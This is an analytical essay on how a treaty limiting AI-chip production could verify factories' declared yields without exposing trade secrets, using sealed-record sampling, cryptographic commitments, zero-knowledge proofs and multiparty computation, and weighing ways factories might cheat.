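In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department invited companies to answer questions about their stocks, delivery times, spare capacity and ratio of new orders to shipments. The questionnaire, published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), also asked sellers to name the top three customers for the products with the longest order backlogs and estimate each customer's share of sales. It did not include a question about yield. Companies could mark answers as confidential if they also filed a public version.

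Even so, TSMC said in October that it would not hand over confidential client information, according to Caixin Global's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had already warned that the government had other tools if companies did not answer. TSMC filed three documents just before the November deadline and said they contained nothing specific to any customer, according to Caixin Global's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). AppleInsider's *TSMC provides chip answers to US, omit confidential customer data*, citing Bloomberg, lists Micron, Western Digital and the Taiwanese foundry UMC among the other companies that sent edited answers. Business Recorder's *TSMC says it did not release any detailed customer data* cites unnamed sources as saying that the two big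 South Korean memory makers also planned to leave out details.

The department still got much of what it wanted. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reports more than 150 responses, including responses from nearly every major chip producer. It gives medians, such as buyers' median stock of the scarcest chips, which fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. It also says the department was following up with companies that had not replied or had given less complete answers than their peers.

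A median was enough to show where the shortage was worst, but could not show that one factory had kept 20,000 chips. The edited answers would be an even bigger problem for a treaty, because an inspector could not tell whether a company had edited them to protect its customers or to hide output.

The 2023 dispute over CHIPS Act applications concerned yield. The act set aside tens of billions of dollars for new American factories, and applicants had to submit detailed financial projections. KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act* (2023) listed yield rates among the required data, along with wafer numbers, operating rates and prices, and quoted an executive at a Korean chip maker who called some of the requirements "hardly acceptable". Tom's Hardware's *Korean Chipmakers Say CHIPS Act Requirements Unacceptable* relayed a report that the companies feared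 disclosing capacity and expected yields would threaten their trade secrets. In The Korea Daily's *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble*, the engineering professor Kim Yong-seok urged the companies to negotiate to provide information other than yields and financial statements.

The published guidance was less strict than these reports suggest. For the preliminary application, NIST's *CHIPS Incentive Program* provides an optional spreadsheet with no field for yield. Applicants enter the number of wafers they expect to sell each month and may discuss yields in the accompanying explanation. For the full application, NIST's *Guiding Principles for Full Application Financial Model* (2023) gives the example of a factory making three types of wafer, each with its own assumptions for capacity, price, utilisation and yield. It also suggests modelling what would happen if operational problems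 lowered yields. NIST did not require applicants to follow these suggestions. The yields were also forecasts, which are less sensitive than a working factory's records, although a company would probably base its forecasts on those records.

Under the rules in NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program*, applicants' information was exempt from public-records requests, and a federal employee who leaked trade secrets could go to prison. Knowingly giving the agency false information was also a crime. But applicants had to let the department share their data with consultants and contractors, and KED Global noted that the review team included a former SK Hynix vice president. A treaty body would have the same difficulty, because most people who understand chip factories have worked in them. It would also employ citizens of rival states, and a state that had ordered a company to lie would not prosecute it.

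The subsidy rules gave companies some reason to forecast honestly. Applicants had to show that they needed the money, so forecasting a very high yield would weaken their case. A very low forecast was also risky, because companies had to give the government a share of any profits that exceeded their projections by more than an agreed margin. A treaty that capped chip output would give companies an incentive only to understate their yields.

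### What factories already share with each other

Manufacturers share data more readily when they get something in return. SEMI, a chip-industry association, runs an annual benchmark called FabMAX for member companies with factories in the Americas, Europe and Japan. According to SEMI's *FOA Surveys & Benchmarks*, it covers more than 200 measures, including line yield, scrap, wafers processed wrongly, wafers shipped, lithography passes and the cost of a wafer. Only participants see the results. SEMI replaces each factory's name with a code, and each participant knows only its own. The Berkeley study disguised company names in a similar way.

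The benchmark shows that factories will report line yield and scrap if their competitors do the same and nobody can identify them. SEMI's list does not mention die yield, which matters most for accelerators. The codes would also protect accelerator makers poorly, because so few factories make accelerators that a participant could probably guess which factory was which from the number of machines or lithography layers.

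FabMAX data might still help a treaty body set limits on declared scrap, if SEMI's members agreed to share the data. Line yield, lithography passes and layer counts from a few dozen factories that reported honestly would show how much scrap and rework is normal, at least for the processes those factories run. Members now have little reason to lie to one another, but if the averages determined how much scrap each factory could declare under a treaty, every member would gain from overstating its scrap.

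### Four ways to check a figure

| Method | What the inspector learns | What a cheat could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed or banded yields | How yield has changed, or a rough range | Understate every figure by the same proportion, or report the bottom of the range |
| A neutral body that sees the raw data and reports only a verdict | Pass or fail | Give the body false data |
| Random sampling of sealed records | The records and rejects in the sample, and a rough idea of the yield | Swap or destroy rejects, or rig the test |
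| Cryptographic computation on hidden data | Whether an agreed statement about the data is true | Enter false data |

An index sets a factory's first reported yield at 100 and expresses later yields relative to it. If the true yield rises from 40 to 44 percent, the index goes from 100 to 110. The factory could report 36 and 39.6 percent and produce the same index, while hiding 24,000 dies from the first 10,000 wafers and 26,400 from the next 10,000.

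Reporting yield as a band fails for a simpler reason. A factory that has to report only that its yield is between 40 and 50 percent can hide up to 60,000 dies per 10,000 wafers and stay within the band. A band one point wide would cut that to 6,000, but it would also reveal the yield to the inspector.

A neutral body could apply much better tests to the raw data, including the regressions and comparisons between products described earlier. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that rival states have all inspected, which would run computations without exposing the underlying data. The proposal is meant for checks on AI development, but the same centre could process wafer maps. It would hold the secrets of competing companies in one place, so spies would try hard to get in.

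Yes-or-no verdicts also reveal information about the yield. If inspectors may ask whether the yield is above 50 percent, then above 25 or 75 depending on the answer, each answer halves the possible range. Seven answers would locate the yield to within one percentage point. A treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

### Sampling sealed records

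Sampling has a major advantage over the other methods because the inspector examines silicon as well as data. It could work as follows for the example factory.

1. As each wafer leaves wafer test, the factory writes a record for every die position, giving the wafer number, the position and the result. It seals each record with a commitment and sends the inspector only the commitments.
2. The factory saws the wafer, sends the good dies to packaging and puts the rejects in a locked store.
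3. The inspector picks wafers and positions at random, after the records are sealed.
4. The factory opens the records for those positions and no others. A position marked good must lead to a registered chip or a die still in stock. A position marked as a reject must lead to a die in the store.
5. The inspector retests the rejects in the sample.

The commitment in step 1 can be a hash, a short code calculated from the record, like the one Cankaya proposes for TSMC's list of chip IDs. The factory adds a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise the inspector could hash both possible records for a die, "pass" and "fail", and see which code matched.

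The factory can send one code instead of 600,000 by hashing the codes together in pairs, hashing the results in pairs, and continuing until a single code covers every die on the 10,000 wafers. To reveal the record for one position later, it shows the inspector that record, its random number and 20 of the intermediate codes, from which the inspector can recalculate the final code.

Neither side should control which dies are chosen. Usually, each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and use the sum to seed the random selection.

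If 5 percent of the supposed rejects actually work, each retest has a 95 percent chance of picking a bad die. The chance that 59 retests all pick bad dies is 0.95 to the power 59, or 4.8 percent, so 59 retests have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one working die. The table shows the same calculation for other shares, using the running example with its 330,400 genuine rejects.

| Share of supposed rejects that work | Working dies among the rejects | Retests for a 95% chance of finding one |
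|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,700 | 598 |
| 1% | 3,300 | 299 |
| 2% | 6,700 | 149 |
| 5% | 17,400 | 59 |
| 10% | 36,700 | 29 |

The inspector does not need to know what yield to expect, because the test is the same for a new process that yields 20 percent and a mature one that yields 60 percent. Uncertainty over defect densities, yield models and learning rates therefore no longer matters. Under the Poisson model, an inspector who knew the factory's true defect density could reliably detect a loss of about 5,100 dies or more. With 299 retests, an inspector who knew nothing about the process could reliably detect a loss of 3,300 or more.

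The inspector would also have to allow for the good dies that honest factories reject by mistake. If 1 percent of an honest factory's rejects were good, the inspector could retest 181 rejects and object only if five or more worked. That rule would have a 95 percent chance of catching a factory where 5 percent of rejects were good, and a less than 4 percent chance of wrongly accusing an honest one. The 1 percent is a guess, and a treaty body would first have to measure the real rate at several factories.

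How the inspector picks the dies also matters. A cheat could take all 17,400 dies from 26 of the 400 lots. An inspector who opened only ten lots would then miss all 26 about half the time, and would have to open 43 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Picking single dies from across the whole store avoids this problem, although staff would have to fetch more boxes.

The sample reveals the approximate yield. To collect 59 rejects, the inspector would open about 100 positions and see how many were good, which would show the yield to within about ten percentage points either way. Collecting 181 rejects would narrow that to between five and six points. An inspector who could also count the whole store would know the yield exactly.

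### How a factory could defeat the retest

A factory could replace the good dies with dead ones, and the retest would then find nothing wrong. The factory would need one dead die of the right design for each good die removed, and it could not use rejects from declared wafers because each of those already has its own place in the store. Scrapped wafers are the easiest source. About 290 of them carry 17,400 dies, and the factory would have that many if it scrapped only 2.9 percent of its wafers late in production. The count would therefore have to include scrapped wafers, and the seals and cameras would have to start at wafer test.

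Electronic IDs would not catch every swap, because a die's ID cannot be read if the die is too damaged to power up. Factories usually saw wafers on a sheet of adhesive film, and the packaging machine picks off the good dies and leaves the bad ones. It would help if the factory stored the film in its frame with the rejects still attached, because the pattern of gaps would have to match the sealed record. At a centimetre each, ten thousand frames would fill roughly 16 cubic metres of shelving.

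Destroying rejects early removes the evidence altogether. Even with an allowance of only 3 percent for broken and lost dies, about 10,000 rejects could go missing without explanation. The MIRI draft treaty counts a defective chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, and this rule would deal with the problem if it covered bare dies. An honest factory that lost a box of rejects would then lose part of its quota, which it would probably consider unfair.

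If every reject stayed under seal until inspectors watched its destruction, no working die in the store would ever run an AI model. Retesting would guard against a state filling the store with good dies, then expelling the inspectors and taking them. A factory that mislabelled 17,400 good dies a month as rejects would have about 209,000 in the store after a year. Destroying each month's rejects soon after the retest would keep that stock small.

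Rigging the test is harder to prevent. If the company's test programme rejects dies that draw slightly too much power, a retest with the same programme will reject them again. In the earlier example, that limit accounted for about 44,000 dies. The inspector would need a different test, based on what the treaty counts as a usable chip. One option is to power up the die, run a fixed calculation on each processing unit and count the units that give the right answer. This would reveal much less about the design than the manufacturer's full set of test patterns.

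The manufacturer could also rig the test equipment. Each design needs its own set of test needles, which the manufacturer would probably supply. Inspectors could mix in known good dies from shipments and check that the tester passed them, but a rigged tester might recognise those dies by their electronic IDs.

### Proving a total without showing it

Sampling requires opening some records. With a zero-knowledge proof, a factory could convince an inspector, without opening any of its sealed records, that a statement about them is true, such as that they add up to the reported yield total.

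Suppose a factory makes three wafers of four dies each, with 3, 2 and 4 good dies. For each wafer it picks a random number r and calculates 2^v × 3^r, where v is the number of good dies. It divides the result by 23 and publishes the remainder as its commitment.

| Wafer | Good dies (v) | Random number (r) | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
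| Total | 9 | 14 | 12 × 8 × 6 = 576, remainder 1 |

When you multiply powers of the same number, the exponents add up, so the product of the three commitments is a commitment to the total. If the factory announces 9 good dies and random numbers that add up to 14, the inspector can check that 2^9 × 3^14 also leaves a remainder of 1. This confirms the total without revealing how many good dies any one wafer had. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent on elliptic curves, because anyone could break a commitment this small by hand.

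A range proof can hide the total as well. Suppose the treaty allows 10 chips. The factory has to show that 10 minus its total is not negative. The inspector can calculate a commitment to that difference from the published figures. The factory writes the difference, 1, as three binary digits, 001, and publishes a commitment to each digit. It then answers a random challenge for each digit. It could do this only if the digit were 0 or 1, and its answers look the same in either case. The inspector checks that the three digit commitments, weighted by 4, 2 and 1, combine into the commitment to the difference. Three binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 7, so the total must lie between 3 and 10.

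Each wafer also needs a range proof, which shows that its count of good dies lies between zero and the number of dies on the wafer. Without one, a factory could commit to minus two good dies on a wafer, lowering its total by two, and the multiplication would still work.

### Adding up figures from several companies

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own figure secret. Suppose factories A, B and C have made 27, 31 and 22 thousand good dies, and a treaty body wants only the combined total. Each factory splits its figure into three random-looking pieces whose sum has that figure as its last two digits. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other factories.

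| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of A's 27 | 64 | 85 | 78 |
| Pieces of B's 31 | 12 | 50 | 69 |
| Pieces of C's 22 | 90 | 07 | 25 |
| Sum, last two digits | 66 | 42 | 72 |

Each factory publishes only the sum of the pieces it holds. The three sums add up to 180, and the last two digits, 80, are the correct total in thousands. Factory A holds one piece of B's figure, and that piece is consistent with any value B might have had.

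The same approach could compare accounts along the supply chain. A logic factory, a memory maker and a packaging plant could each enter its shipments and receipts, and the computation would output only whether the figures matched to within, say, 1 percent. This would take more steps than the sum, because hidden numbers are harder to compare than to add. Inspectors could then use memory and packaging as second counts without any company showing its records to another.

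### What exists and what it cannot check

Nobody appears to have built a system of this kind for chip yields. The closest recent work, *BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026), lets a buyer check a circuit design before paying for it, without the seller having to show it. The seller turns each design into a long logical formula and disguises it. The buyer picks one without the seller learning which, and both sides' computers then test together whether the hidden design has the property the buyer wants. The system worked on 12 of 13 real designs. Searching a logical formula takes far more computation than adding up 10,000 wafer counts, so computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle to doing this for yields.

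The buyer can speed up the checks by revealing which signals in the circuit matter to it, so that the software can ignore the rest. Inspectors and factories would also be tempted to give up some secrecy for speed.

BlindMarket also assumes that both sides follow the procedure and enter genuine data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest party could make the result wrong by entering malformed data, but leave that problem to stronger methods. Such methods can force a factory to use the same figures throughout, but none can verify that the figures are true. If the factory in the toy example recorded one good die on the second wafer instead of two, it would publish a different commitment, prove a total of 8 and pass every check. A wafer left out of the records would not affect the proof.

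The proofs therefore need a physical check. If inspectors choose which chips to retest from the same sealed records that the proofs use, the retests show whether the records match the chips, and the proofs show that the declared total follows from the records. Test machines that sign each result as they produce it would also make the records harder to change later, though they would still sign results from a rigged test programme.

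Staff can also provide evidence, and Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as checks on AI development. They say the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal they are, while the success of interviews depends on how well those accomplices can lie. Swapping thousands of dies would involve technicians, warehouse staff and guards, but tightening a limit in a test programme might take only two or three engineers.

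Sharing only the results of a calculation does not always protect the data behind it. In *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (Lee, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), several parties train a shared model to recognise circuit features in microscope images. Each keeps its images and sends only the changes that training makes to the model. The shared model did better than one trained by a single party, but attackers could reconstruct the images from the changes each party sent. A yield total reveals far less than a model update, but a body that released many statistics from the same wafer maps would still have to check what someone could work out by combining them.

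### What declared totals reveal

This secrecy would be pointless if the yield could be calculated from the treaty's other declarations. A production treaty might well require factories to declare both wafer starts and chips shipped. In the opening example, the factory started 60,000 dies and shipped 32,490 accelerators, an overall yield of 54 percent after losses on the line, at wafer test and in packaging. Monthly declarations would also show how fast the factory's yield was improving.

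A register of chip IDs could reveal much more. The standard electronic ID encodes a chip's lot, wafer and position, so inspectors, or a spy with access to the whole register, could mark the registered chips on a drawing of each wafer. Most of the gaps would be rejects, so they would have nearly the complete wafer map. A treaty could avoid this by registering a random serial number for each chip and sealing the link to its ID with a commitment, to be opened only when inspectors found a suspicious chip.

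Rounding shipment figures would do little to hide the yield. Shipments rounded to the nearest 10,000 would still give the yield of the 600,000-die factory to within a point. Blurring the yield by five points in either direction would require a rounding error of up to 30,000 dies, more than the 20,700 the factory could hide by declaring a defect density of 0.11. States could see rounded totals while inspectors saw exact ones, but then the inspectors would know the yield.

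Combining several factories' totals hides each factory's figure better when more factories take part. With three, as in the multiparty example, any two could subtract their combined figures from the total and learn the third's. With two, each could learn the other's by subtracting its own. There are few makers of accelerator dies, and several proposed treaties would involve only a handful of states, each of which may have one important manufacturer.

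A treaty could also require one total instead of two. If it capped wafer starts and counted every die on them as a chip, the factory would never have to state its yield and would gain nothing by lying about it. Countries with poor yields would have reason to refuse the deal, because a factory with a 20 percent yield would get 120,000 working dies from 10,000 wafers, while one with a 44.9 percent yield would get 270,000. Inspectors would also not know how many chips to look for in data centres, so a treaty that tracked each chip would still need the second total, the number of working chips.
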